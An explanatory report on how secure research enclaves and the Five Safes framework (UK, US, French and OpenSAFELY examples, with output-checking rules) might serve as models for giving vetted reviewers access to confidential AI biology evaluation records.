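# Secure research enclaves and the Five Safes as models for holding confidential AI biology evaluation materials

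## What research enclaves are and what an AI biology evaluation leaves behind

A research enclave is a controlled computing environment where approved outsiders analyse sensitive data without taking it away. Statistical agencies and health services run enclaves for business surveys, tax files and patient records, often calling them trusted research environments or secure data environments. The custodian, the body that holds the data and decides who may use it, commonly describes its controls using the Five Safes, a framework that divides data access into safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs.

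Developers of AI models now hold material that raises a similar problem. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and publish the scores with a description of the test. They withhold most of the underlying records, partly because those could also help someone make a weapon. Outsiders therefore have little they can use to check the scores, but an enclave might let them examine the records.

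### Why agencies stopped choosing between publishing data and locking it away

Statistical offices publish tables, but researchers often want the microdata used to make them, meaning the separate record for each person, household or firm. For a long time, a data custodian could either blur those records until nobody was recognisable and publish the result, or keep them in the building.

Blurring the data worked tolerably well for households. Jarmin notes in an article on the US research data centres that researchers had been able to get public microdata from the census and household surveys since the 1960s, but confidentiality ruled out similar files for businesses. A household sample contains thousands of broadly similar people, whereas an industry may contain only three large firms, which anyone who knows the trade can identify by size alone. Ritchie (2008) wrote in *Secure access to confidential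 microdata* that for business and health data, "anonymisation tends to destroy all of the data of interest" to a statistical researcher.

In the United States, the remedy was to bring researchers to the records. The Census Bureau opened a unit for this in 1982, and *The Center for Economic Studies 1982-2007* covers its history. At first the arrangement was practical only for people who could work at the Bureau's headquarters near Washington. Penn State's *Expanding Access to Census Data* describes a project to remove that limit with a pilot centre in Boston. That centre, the first remote one, opened in 1994, according to the Census Bureau's *Boston* page.

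Britain had nothing equivalent for business data when the Office for National Statistics (ONS) began to work out a strategy at the end of 2002. Felix Ritchie, an ONS economist, devised a security model for its planned laboratory. According to *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023), the proposal that reached the ONS board in early 2003 had four dimensions: projects, people, settings and outputs. The Virtual Microdata Laboratory opened in January 2004 with ten academic users. Ritchie compared it to a physical laboratory where guards search visitors on the way in and out and nobody inside can communicate with the outside world. In the virtual laboratory, software did the guarding. Researchers still had to book a session and travel to a secure room, as South and Corti recall in *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service (SRS)*. By early 2008 the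 laboratory had 89 live projects and had trained around 400 people.

By then ONS had added safe data so that the framework could describe everything it released, including open files. The name "Five Safes" came from a researcher in New Zealand in the early 2010s. Green and Ritchie list the statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway among those that formally describe their research data centres this way. They also found that academic references to the framework rose from 2 in 2014 to 96 in 2022. South Australia wrote the five dimensions into a data-sharing law in 2016.

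Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026) find in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* that using confidential US data through this kind of access is associated with more papers in top journals and more citations, but that the users are mostly established researchers at prestigious institutions. A custodian can therefore keep materials confidential and still have only a small group of people able to check one another's work.

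### Five dimensions, set together

In *The 'Five Safes'*, Ritchie poses a question for each dimension. Suppose an economist wants firm-level survey returns to study how a higher minimum wage affected small manufacturers.

- Safe projects: is this use of the data appropriate? A study of wages is. Looking up a rival's payroll is not.
- Safe people: can the custodian trust the researchers to use the data properly? The economist takes a compulsory course in handling confidential records.
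- Safe settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use? She works on a machine without email or internet access.
- Safe data: could the file itself identify somebody? The custodian removes the company names and leaves turnover exact, so in this case it could.
- Safe outputs: do the results give a respondent away? Staff hold back a table in which one cell describes a single factory.

The word "safe" is slightly misleading, because each dimension is a scale and a custodian can leave one low if the others make up for it. Ritchie compares this to eating out. A Michelin-starred restaurant, a family restaurant and a greasy spoon differ in price, quality and speed, but any of them may provide a good meal. Green and Ritchie show how the controls could differ for three versions of the same dataset.

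| Control on | Open file on the internet | Licensed download | Secure facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Some (online application) | High (application with human review) |
| People | None | Some (licence) | High (compulsory training) |
| Settings | None | Some (online guidance) | High (isolated environment) |
| Outputs | None | None | High (manual review of every output) |
| Data | Very high (full anonymisation) | High (for example, little geographical detail) | Minimal (removal of direct identifiers) |

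Anyone can take the open file and use it for any purpose, so the file itself has to provide all the protection. For that case, *Using the Five Safes*, a web guide to the framework, advises data holders to "fully anonymise the data and forget about the other safes". The file in the locked room is barely altered, so its protection depends on the other safes instead. The planners of the ONS laboratory always assumed that the data inside were unsafe.

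People plan the dimensions separately and then judge them jointly. A lawyer can decide whether a project is proper by assuming that colleagues will supply a suitable room and training, and the custodian later checks whether those assumptions hold in combination. In *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*, from the UK regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the leaders of an ONS data service likewise warn against treating the five as separate minimum standards. Judging the dimensions jointly still leaves open where a custodian should set each scale, which is one source of the disputes over the framework.

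*The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) usefully separates two movements of information. Detailed data go to a few researchers, and outputs later go to the general public. The paper rates a physical enclave as having very high control over settings, high control over people, projects and outputs, and low control over data. Green and Ritchie class the protection in an open file under data, but Bailie and Gong class it under outputs because the file goes to the public without going through researchers first.

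### What a biology evaluation produces

AI developers and outside testers run several kinds of biology evaluation. A benchmark gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, many of them about laboratory work. Red-teamers test whether they can get harmful help from the model. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search, often in a randomised trial.

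An AI biology evaluation produces far more than a score. The fullest public guide to what it produces is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and drew up with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, and each criterion has a minimum and a full-credit version. The criteria apply to the model report (or system card), the document in which a developer describes its safety tests of a new model.

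| Material | What it contains | What STREAM asks the developer to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The questions or tasks | How many there are, and one example with an answer, in redacted form if need be |
| Evaluation transcripts | The full record of each session: prompts, replies, tool calls and, where kept, written reasoning | An account of the prompting, tools and safeguards in use, with example prompts if possible |
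| Answer keys and rubrics | The right answers, or the rules for awarding points | Who wrote them, and how anyone checked them |
| Human grades | Scores, instructions to graders, disagreements | The graders' number and qualifications, the procedure, a measure of agreement |
| Automated grades | Scores from a second AI model, with its instructions | Which model, an example of its instructions, its agreement with human graders |
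| Scoring code | The program that turns grades into a reported figure | The scoring method, summary figures and their uncertainty |
| Human comparison data | Answers from people who sat the same test | Who they were, how the developer recruited them, how they scored |
| Uplift trial data | Participants' work with and without the model | Outside the scope of version 1 |

Answer keys, rubrics, grader instructions and scores together make up the grading materials.

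The right-hand column contains almost only descriptions. A developer could meet every criterion while showing readers just one question from each test, and readers couldn't check whether the answer key is right about the others. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard covers the quality of reporting, and that a report can comply with it even if the evaluation is badly flawed.

Problems in the parts of an evaluation that readers do not see can make its score misleading. A rubric that rejects correct answers in alternative units will lower a capable model's score. Automated graders have favoured models from their own family. A low score may also come from a refusal or a faulty test set-up rather than ignorance. Readers could tell which from the transcripts, but not from a percentage. In a test for dangerous abilities, errors that lower the score are the most worrying because they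 make the model look safer than it is.

### What readers could check in 2025

The evidence on actual practice comes only from spring 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three model reports from that period against STREAM: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time. For 16 of the 23 criteria in their count, at least one report met the criterion fully or in part. No report met any of the other seven, even in part. No report contained an example question, a full account of elicitation (the prompting, tools and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance), or a concrete statement of which results would have overturned its conclusions. Individual benchmarks met fewer criteria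 than the three reports combined. The best-documented benchmark in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least in part, and the best-documented one in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23.

All three graders helped write the standard, and they concede that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their marks, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The models are also several generations old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so the counts may be too harsh for current reports.

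Their case studies show how missing details can make evaluation results hard to interpret. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks a model to find faults in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, in which the model must pick out every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. The question sets differed slightly, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when the o3 report appeared. Still, scores in the easier format had most likely reached a ceiling, which concealed a real gain. SecureBio could make this comparison because the test was its own. Outsiders could not do the same for the private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" in Anthropic's Opus 4 report,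 where readers cannot even tell whether the questions call for recalling facts or for planning.

### Why the materials stay private, and what might be done

Some of the secrecy is justified by information hazards, which are risks of harm from true information becoming known. McCaslin and colleagues give the examples of detailed information about how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, about critical steps of an attack, and about particular pathogens when the facts are not widely known. Test items may contain such details, and a transcript of a model answering well may contain more of them than the question did.

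Contamination is a separate worry because later models may train on a test that appears online, and their scores then mean little. Developers may also regard their elicitation methods as commercially valuable. An enclave could in principle address all these concerns, but some leaks would do more harm than others. Leaking a working protocol would be worse than contaminating a benchmark, which can be replaced, because nobody can withdraw the protocol once it has spread.

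Official advice leaves room for controlled sharing. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department for innovation and industry, recommends withholding question-and-answer sets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the public, but says evaluators might share them in limited contexts with carefully vetted recipients who have a legitimate need to know. STREAM takes a similar but lighter approach. A developer may leave a hazardous detail out of its report if it gives the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement about it. Readers must then rely on that statement, whereas in an enclave several researchers could test the same records and disagree in public.

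Outside reviewers already negotiate access to confidential material. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave non-public information to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and let it publish its Frontier Risk Report without needing their approval. The published report leaves out some supporting context, and METR did not mark each omission. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends the Five Safes and trusted research environments for hazardous biological data, but only for data used to train AI models, not for records of testing them.

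Escrow is a more limited arrangement in which a holder keeps deposited materials and releases or opens them only on agreed conditions. A developer could deposit its transcripts the day it publishes a model report, and the holder would open them if somebody later disputed a score. That would guard against later changes to the record, but nobody could work on the transcripts in the meantime.

A research enclave is a room or service that controls what approved people may see and take away. It is different from a hardware enclave, which is a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator while the processor computes on it.

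The question is whether vetted outsiders could find errors in evaluation materials without spreading those materials. Participant data from uplift trials seem the easiest to handle, because they consist of a separate confidential record for each participant, much like the survey microdata that enclaves already hold. Other evaluation materials fit the enclave model less well. Bailie and Gong treat the Five Safes as a theory of statistical releases, which are meant to describe a population rather than the particular entities in it. An economist can leave the enclave with only an average and have what she needs. But a reviewer who discovers that an answer key is wrong about one step of a laboratory protocol has a finding about that specific step, and she may have to reveal the correct step to convince anyone else.

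## How a project passes through an enclave

The Secure Research Service is the current form of the laboratory that ONS opened in 2004. *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), by ADR UK, a programme that helps to fund the service, reports over 6,000 accredited researchers. About 1,900 of them are working at any given time, on about 800 live projects, and researchers can apply to use 142 datasets. ONS counted 868 current projects in July 2026, and 254 projects had started in the previous twelve months.

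For some years ONS ran a second platform, the Integrated Data Service. In July 2025 ONS announced that it would keep the Secure Research Service going indefinitely, while the Integrated Data Service took no new applications for external research. Its website had closed by October, according to ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025).

### From application to closure in Britain

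The economist from the earlier example, who wants firm-level returns to study the minimum wage, has to become an accredited researcher before anyone considers her project. ONS asks for a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, at lower second class or above, or three years of quantitative research experience. She takes a free course on data security, personal responsibility, the Five Safes and statistical disclosure control (methods for preventing published statistics from revealing facts about an identifiable person or firm), and must pass a test at the end. She also accepts a declaration committing her to protect confidentiality. Her name then goes on a public register, unless she gives the UK Statistics Authority a reason to leave it off.

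Full accreditation lasts five years, and she must pass the test again to renew it. A junior colleague who lacks the qualifications can get provisional accreditation for three years. He needs a fully accredited supervisor at the same organisation, who oversees all his projects and accepts responsibility if he breaches his declaration.

She then applies for approval of the project. She adds the datasets she needs to a "shopping basket" in an online catalogue and fills in a form. The application goes to the Research Accreditation Panel. The UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* explains that three panel members, at least one of them independent, judge it by correspondence against a published code of practice. Although she is accredited, she can't access any data until the panel has approved a use for them.

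Where she may work depends on the data. Each dataset's owner sets conditions, and ONS sorts these into three access levels:

- Level 1 data are available only in a dedicated secure room.
- Level 2 adds the offices of organisations that have signed a security agreement with ONS.
- Level 3 adds researchers' homes, if the organisation's agreement covers them.

A project takes the strictest level of any dataset in it. If the economist has been working at home and adds one Level 1 file, the whole project moves to a secure room. If her employer has no agreement, she has to use a secure room even for Level 3 data.

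ONS has secure rooms at its offices in Titchfield and Newport, open on weekdays from nine to four. Researchers can also book a SafePod, a self-contained room that meets the same standards, usually at a university. To work from home, the economist must use her employer's device and private network, and she may log in only from the address she has registered. She may pick up her phone only to receive a login code. ONS never allows access from outside the UK. It monitors the service continuously, and anyone who uses the wrong route risks suspension and further sanctions.

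Inside the enclave, the researcher can read individual records, from which ONS has removed direct identifiers. She must ask staff to release her results, and they check that the results don't identify anybody. This check can't stop her from disclosing what she remembers, so the service also relies on her training, her declaration and the threat of punishment. She can lose her access, and under the Digital Economy Act 2017 unlawful disclosure is a crime that carries up to two years in prison. According to ADR UK's *Introducing the Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service at ONS*, she uses the same online service to report changes to her plans or team and to close the project when the work is finished.

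### Sworn researchers in the United States

The American research data centres admit only researchers whom the Census Bureau has sworn in. There are now 37 centres, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page. Researchers apply through a portal shared by 16 federal statistical agencies and units. Most of the Bureau's business data contain tax information, for which the Bureau and the tax authority apply further criteria.

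The economist would also have to show that her project helps the Bureau. The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) says that the Bureau swears in outsiders to further its own agenda and that nobody has a right to an appointment. By law only sworn people may examine individual returns, so the Bureau gives each researcher Special Sworn Status, which makes her a kind of temporary staff member. The Congressional Research Service notes that she undergoes a background investigation and gives her fingerprints. She must also have lived in the country for at least three of the past five years. If she discloses confidential information, she faces the same penalties as a Bureau employee, which are a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Her duty of confidentiality lasts for life.

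Confidential Census and tax files are stored on servers in Maryland, not at the centres. The researcher works at a thin client, a terminal that can only display what the server sends and pass back her typing and mouse movements. She cannot use the internet or download files. The room has surveillance cameras, and Bureau staff monitor logs of her activity, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*.

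She can see individual records in detail. She can also make printouts and handwritten notes, but they must stay in the laboratory until she locks them up or shreds them. If she wants her notes released, she types them up and submits them for review. Under the handbook, results she remembers also need review before release. She may not put an unreviewed result into an email from memory, even to a Bureau employee, or discuss one with her co-author over lunch. A general pattern in the data counts as a result. Even revealing that a particular firm appears in the data is a disclosure.

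The law can punish a researcher for disclosing what she remembers, but a secure terminal can't stop her from remembering it. Statistical agencies can accept this risk, partly because a person retains very little of a file with thousands of turnover figures. The hazardous part of a biology evaluation might be a single sentence about a laboratory step, which an expert would remember without trying. A company that held such material could copy the terminals and the output review, but not the criminal penalties, which come from a statute written for census and survey returns. It would have to rely on contracts or on whatever other laws cover the material.

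Some researchers can work from home, but anyone new to the centres must start their first project in one of the laboratories. The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* page, last revised in April 2025, requires every dataset in the project to be eligible for remote access. The researcher designates one room, and an administrator inspects it by video at least once a year. Six agencies and units, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics, do not allow remote access.

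For breaches the Census Bureau has a graded set of sanctions. The first question is whether the information would have passed review if the researcher had asked. If it would, she has broken procedure without exposing anyone:

- After a first offence the Bureau suspends her access for a time and sends a warning letter, normally with a copy to her head of department or dean.
- After a second, she cannot apply for a new project for one year once the current one expires, and the head of her institution usually hears of it.
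- After a third, she loses her sworn status and can never apply again.

The Bureau imposes harsher penalties when the disclosure breaks the confidentiality laws themselves. It immediately suspends the researcher's sworn status, and may ban her for life and refer the case for prosecution. Two or more breaches within twelve months may also close the centre temporarily or permanently. The rules encourage researchers to report their own accidental mistakes, since those who do may be spared the letter to their dean.

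To close an American project, the lead researcher certifies how it benefited the Bureau, which withholds the final results until she does. She also returns her badge. The files stay on the system for two years and then move to a tape archive. If a journal asks for revisions, she can reopen the project at most twice, for up to a year each time.

She must also leave a technical report with enough detail about data, code and workflow for another authorised researcher to reproduce the work. If the report contains figures that the Bureau has not cleared for publication, it remains confidential, but its abstract goes on a public website. This arrangement might help the reviewer who finds an error in one step of a protocol. She could record the exact error where other approved people can check it and publish only that it exists, though outside readers would have to trust her or the people who checked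 it.

All 13 federal statistical agencies, including those behind the centres, have lost staff since January 2025, and six have lost at least a third of their workforce, according to an American Statistical Association review described in the Data Rescue Project's *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies*. The SAP newsletter's *A New SAP Portal is Coming!* (2026) announced that the application portal was due to freeze for about three weeks from 26 May 2026 while a new contractor took over.

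A Commerce Department order restricts the use of random noise as a protection for official statistics. The handbook often requires noise in results about small areas, so the order could have disrupted the centres' work. Brookings' *What's the noise?* lists certain research data centre projects as exempt. According to the Data Foundation's *Accuracy, Access and Confidentiality*, Census leaders also said the order does not cover research from the centres if it carries the standard disclaimer, though they were still reviewing projects done jointly with Bureau staff.

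### A sealed terminal in France

France's secure data access centre, CASD, opened in 2010 and allowed remote work from the start. Its founders built the SD-Box, a small sealed terminal that CASD delivers to the researcher's institution. The researcher plugs in a screen, a keyboard and a network cable, then logs in with a smart card and a fingerprint. CASD's director, Kamel Gadouche, explained the design in *Le Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD)* (2019). Other countries had let researchers connect through software on their own computers, which he thought gave too little security because the custodian does not control those computers.

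Before that, a project using official statistics or tax data goes to a statistical secrecy committee, whose members include data producers and researchers. The committee considers the purpose of the research, the relevance of the data and whether the applicant is really a researcher. A public authority makes the final decision, and the data producer must agree. The researcher then attends a session on the law and the security rules at CASD's premises, where CASD records her fingerprints and gives her the card. Her institution must keep the box in a lockable room, with the screen visible only to its user. She must remove her card whenever she leaves the terminal, even for a moment.

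The researcher can see detailed records on the screen and analyse them freely, but she can't print, transfer files or copy and paste from the box to anything else. She places any results she wants to take out in a reserved area of the server. For some data, CASD staff check the files before sending them. For other data, such as health data, she declares that she has followed the rules and receives the files automatically, while CASD keeps copies for five years for later checks. Checking after release can identify a careless researcher but can't recall what she has already taken, so it is a poor choice for text that is dangerous in itself.

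CASD also asks outside firms to attack its system. Its *Certifications & Security* describes four scenarios. In the most demanding, testers receive a terminal, a valid card and an account, and try to retrieve a file, open another project's files or take over another user's identity. Four audits went well, by CASD's own account. The scenarios cover attacks on the technology, but not an authorised user who remembers what they read on the screen.

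CASD differs most from the other designs in how many custodians it serves. Each data producer can name who may use its data, limit the length of their access and set the confidentiality rules, while CASD runs the equipment and handles the contracts with researchers. Gadouche reported that producers paid nothing to deposit data and that users paid a little over €1,000 a year on average. In 2013, 16 per cent of projects combined data from two or three producers. By 2019, 52 per cent of about 500 projects used data from several. Competing AI developers might accept a similar service more readily than one another as custodians, and reviewers could then compare tests across companies in one place. However, the French producers are mostly public bodies that do not compete.

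### Code that goes in without its author

Unlike the other three designs, OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English health records, does not let researchers view the data. It covers the primary care records of over 58 million people. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* describes how the platform worked in 2023, when every project still needed a purpose related to COVID-19.

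The researcher takes the same kind of course as the British economist, but she must also show that she has experience with health records and can write and share code. NHS England approves the project. She then writes her analysis on her own computer and tests it on dummy data, which OpenSAFELY generates in the right format without describing real patients. When the code works, the platform runs it on the real records inside the servers of the companies that already hold them for general practitioners, so no patient-level data move.

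OpenSAFELY separates four levels of access:

1. The record companies' own developers see the raw records.
2. A small number of OpenSAFELY engineers see a version with pseudonyms in place of direct identifiers.
3. A similarly small group of staff see the extract that a study's code has produced, so that they can check its quality.
4. The researcher sees only aggregated results, on a remote desktop.

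The researcher can therefore copy her own code freely, but she never sees a patient's record. The most she could memorize is an uncleared aggregate, such as a count of three patients with a rare disease. Two people independently check the results before release.

The platform also publishes a log of all the analysis code it has run on patient data, and the code becomes public within a year. The log lets a sceptical reader see, in principle, if a team ran six versions of an analysis and reported only one. The other three services also monitor their users, but for their own purposes.

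However, the researcher cannot inspect the records herself. She works with variables that others have defined, and she depends on staff to notice if an oddity in a single record is distorting her result. This is often tolerable for counting and modelling. A reviewer of a biology evaluation could use such a system to recompute a total score or the agreement between graders without seeing a question, but she could not discover that an answer key is wrong, because somebody has to read the question and the key to do that.

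The table sets the four designs against the five dimensions, with OpenSAFELY as it stood in 2023.

| Dimension | Secure Research Service | US research data centres | CASD | OpenSAFELY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | Three panel members, at least one independent, approve each project | Agencies approve; work on Census data must benefit the Bureau | A committee advises, a public authority decides and the data producer must agree | NHS England approves; COVID-19 purposes only |
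| People | Degree or experience, course, test, declaration | Background investigation, sworn status, yearly training, lifelong duty of confidentiality | Proof of being a researcher, training session, signed conditions | Course, signed agreement, coding skills, experience with health records |
| Settings | Secure room, approved office or home, depending on the data | Screen-only terminal in a laboratory, or one inspected room at home | Sealed terminal with smart card and fingerprint | Code runs where the records already are; results appear on a remote desktop |
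| Data | De-identified records, which the researcher can read | Detailed records, which the researcher can read | Detailed records, which the researcher can read but not alter | Pseudonymised records, which the researcher cannot see; dummy data for writing code |
| Outputs | Staff check before release | Staff check before release | Staff check before release, or afterwards for some data | Two independent checks before release; public log of code run |

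## How outputs are checked before release

Before a researcher can take results out of an enclave, somebody usually reviews them for confidential material. This review is called output checking, and the files wait for it in an airlock, the enclave's controlled exit. The checker assesses whether a result could reveal something about an identifiable person or firm, not whether the result is correct. If the economist studying the minimum wage adjusted for inflation with the wrong index, her table can still pass without comment.

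*Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) advises data services not to check the quality of outputs unless a flaw affects confidentiality. A checker may point out a statistical mistake, but the researcher can ignore the comment. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that researchers take less care when they expect the enclave to catch their errors. Clearing an output is therefore not evidence that its findings are correct, and an enclave for AI evaluations would need another way to establish whether its reviewers were right.

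### Small counts, subtraction and dominant firms

The simplest rule is a threshold, the minimum number of people or firms behind any published figure. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) applies a threshold of ten to an invented table of graduates.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 212 | 104 | 316 |
| College | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Vocational school | 18 | 4 | 22 |
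| Total | 251 | 116 | 367 |

The cells with 8 and 4 women fail. If the researcher blanks them out, she also has to remove or recalculate the totals, because otherwise a reader can subtract the 21 men from the college total of 29 and recover the 8. Or she can merge the two small rows into one called "Other", with 39 men and 12 women, so that every cell passes. Training courses recommend merging, partly because a researcher who has rethought her categories is likely to use the new ones in her other tables.

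Three people is the lowest minimum cell size with a clear statistical justification. In a cell of two, either person could subtract their own value from the total and learn the other's, whereas in a cell of three, two people would have to collude to learn the third's. Most organisations set the minimum at five or ten to leave a margin. Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues interviewed the operators of 22 enclaves, most of them British, for *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (2022). Seven enclaves required at least five people in a cell, two required at least ten, and eight varied the minimum with the study and the data.

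A table cell that counts many people can also reveal private information about them. If a table shows that every student in a survey had taken cannabis, anyone who knows that a particular student took part learns that the student had taken it. Checkers therefore look at cells that contain nobody or everybody, although some of these are harmless. For example, readers learn nothing new from a table showing that no patient over 80 has a living parent.

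Two tables may each pass a check but together reveal information about one person. Suppose a researcher reports that 19 of 47 patients at a clinic have had treatment for depression and 28 have not. In a later table she leaves out the one patient who has moved abroad, and reports 18 treated and 28 untreated out of 46. Every count is above ten, but anyone who knows who moved abroad can subtract the second table from the first and learn that this patient had treatment.

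Statisticians call this differencing, and with averages it can reveal an exact amount. In Ritchie's example, 16 villagers earn £49,125 on average. The researcher drops the highest earner as an outlier, and the average for the other 15 is £32,400. Sixteen times the first average minus fifteen times the second is £300,000, which is what the missing villager earns. A checker can catch this only by comparing the new table with earlier ones. Ritchie thinks the danger is mostly within a single project, because separate teams rarely divide the data in quite the same way, but he concedes that there is very little evidence on how often it happens.

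Business totals need another test, because one firm can account for most of a figure. For example, an industry might have a turnover of £1,000 million, of which the largest firm has £700 million, the second largest £250 million and all the others together £50 million. The second firm can subtract its own turnover from the published total and conclude that the largest firm turns over at most £750 million, which is only about 7 per cent too high.

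The p% rule is meant to prevent such close guesses. The checker adds up every firm except the two largest and compares the sum with the largest:

total − largest − second largest ≥ p% of largest

With p set at 10, the small firms would need a combined turnover of at least 70. They have 50, so the total fails, even if there are dozens of them and the cell easily meets the threshold for counts. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter wording that leaves out the three largest firms, which would also guard against the second and third pooling what they know. Another common rule caps the share of the largest few contributors, and here the top two have 95 per cent.

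A checker who sees only the finished table can't apply dominance rules, because a published total doesn't show whether one firm dominates it. According to Green and colleagues, these are the rules that data services typically omit.

Other results need much less attention. A regression coefficient combines all the records in a way that nobody can realistically undo, provided that the model has enough observations. The usual minimum is ten more than the number of quantities it estimates. Ritchie's guide sorts statistics into 14 groups by the risks they share. It classes coefficients and significance tests as safe, and counts, averages and maximum values as unsafe. A checker may therefore find little to worry about in an economics paper that consists mainly of regressions.

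### When a checker may make an exception

Under rules-based checking with a threshold of ten, a table cell with a count of nine is never released. Under principles-based checking, the threshold is a rule of thumb, so a researcher can ask for an exception if the result discloses nothing confidential and matters to her research, and if she makes only a few such requests. The checker makes the final decision and may also require a higher threshold than usual when the data are especially sensitive.

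It is hard to write a fixed rule for checking outputs, for example when a table contains zeros. A table showing that nobody in a region earned above a certain amount reveals something about everyone who lives there, but one showing that nobody born without an organ developed cancer of that organ reveals nothing. A rule that treated all zeros alike would either block both tables or release both.

When deciding on an exception, the checker looks for a plausible chain of events that would lead to someone being identified. Ritchie recommends assuming that an output is safe and then trying to find such a chain. Nobody can prove that a figure will never identify anyone, and a checker who insists on proof can always think of one more scenario. His argument depends on research statistics being very low risk. That assumption seems fair for wage tables, but it would be a bad one for text that might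 contain part of a laboratory protocol.

The argument for fixed rules is that they are cheap and predictable, because staff can apply them with little training and no negotiation. Green and colleagues reply that every rules-based service allows informal exceptions, so it needs trained staff anyway. They say it also treats researchers less evenly, because nobody has written down the grounds for an exception. They accept that judgement could introduce errors or favouritism, but say there is little evidence of it. Ritchie, one of the guide's four authors, also led the team that ONS commissioned to design a course for output checkers, so the assessment comes partly from people with a stake in the method. Still, according to *Quantitative Data*, a guidance page for output checkers, all the major secure environments for social science and public health in the UK, except Northern Ireland's, are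 principles-based.

Ritchie's guide also assumes that the researcher is honest. A researcher who falsified results to smuggle data out would probably escape detection, so the guide leaves that risk to the vetting of researchers.

### What the software checks

ACRO is a free package that runs many of these tests while the researcher works. It is part of SACRO (semi-automated checking of research outputs), a wider toolkit that adds a viewer for the checkers. The researcher prepares a table or regression with her usual commands in Python, R or Stata. Once she is satisfied, she runs the command again with "acro" in front of it. The software produces the result and tests it against the enclave's limits for that dataset. Because it has access to the underlying records, it can detect a dominant firm that a person looking at the finished table would miss.

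The researcher sees at once whether the result passes, fails or needs review. She can have the software blank out or round the offending cells, or keep them and give a reason for an exception. A checker then reads the results, test reports and reasons, and decides whether to release the results. Preen and colleagues stress that a pass means only that the result has met the minimum checks staff would otherwise do by hand, and doesn't certify that it is safe.

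ACRO does not compare tables with one another, so both clinic tables, with 47 and 46 patients, would pass. Preen and colleagues explain that enclaves often lack clear rules for such comparisons, and that the software would also have to find the earlier outputs and know how the researcher had made them. People must therefore check for differencing themselves. They must also judge requests for exceptions and any output that is not a standard statistic. Green and colleagues expect the tool to replace one of the two people who normally check a routine output.

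Trained machine-learning models are harder to check because they are large sets of numbers that a person cannot read. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) warned that a model may reveal confidential data even when a checker can see nothing wrong with it. Of the 22 enclaves covered by Kavianpour and colleagues' interviews, five let researchers take trained models out, eight prohibited it and five were prepared to consider it.

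*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a separate package for this problem. Before training, it warns the researcher about settings that tend to make a model memorise individual records. After training, it attacks the model in several ways.

A membership attack tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. It exploits the fact that models often respond more confidently to records they were trained on than to new ones. SACRO-ML includes a worst-case version, in which the attacking program is trained on the model's responses to records already labelled as training data or not, labels a real attacker would not have. If the program still does little better than chance, the enclave has some reassurance about attacks that nobody has invented yet. The package checks the risk to the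 most exposed individuals as well as the average risk, because a model with a low average risk can still reveal that a few patients were in the training data.

An attribute attack starts with a record that has one value missing, such as a diagnosis. The program tries every possible value and notes which one makes the model most confident. It does this for people in the training data and for people outside it, then divides the first group's success rate by the second's. Some success with the second group is expected, because a useful model has learned that certain conditions go together, but a ratio above 1 counts as a leak about the people in the training data. For example, if the program recovers the diagnosis for 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, the ratio is 1.5.

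The package doesn't set a threshold for acceptable leakage. Green and colleagues say that specialists broadly agree on which models are definitely safe or unsafe, but that most models probably fall in between. For AI evaluations, the issue would arise if a reviewer trained an automated grader on confidential transcripts and wanted to take it away. These attacks could show whether the grader revealed which transcripts it was trained on, but not whether it had absorbed hazardous knowledge.

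### How well the checking works

Researchers using OpenSAFELY submit a form describing each file and the protections they have applied. Two checkers each mark every file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. They reject types of output that the platform never releases, such as results for a single general practice. The checkers are researchers who also use the platform. According to the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023), they take a course and must then pass an assessment made up of sample requests and an essay-style question. The platform's exit tool now also automatically restricts very large files and certain file types, as the Bennett Institute explains in its history of the project (2025).

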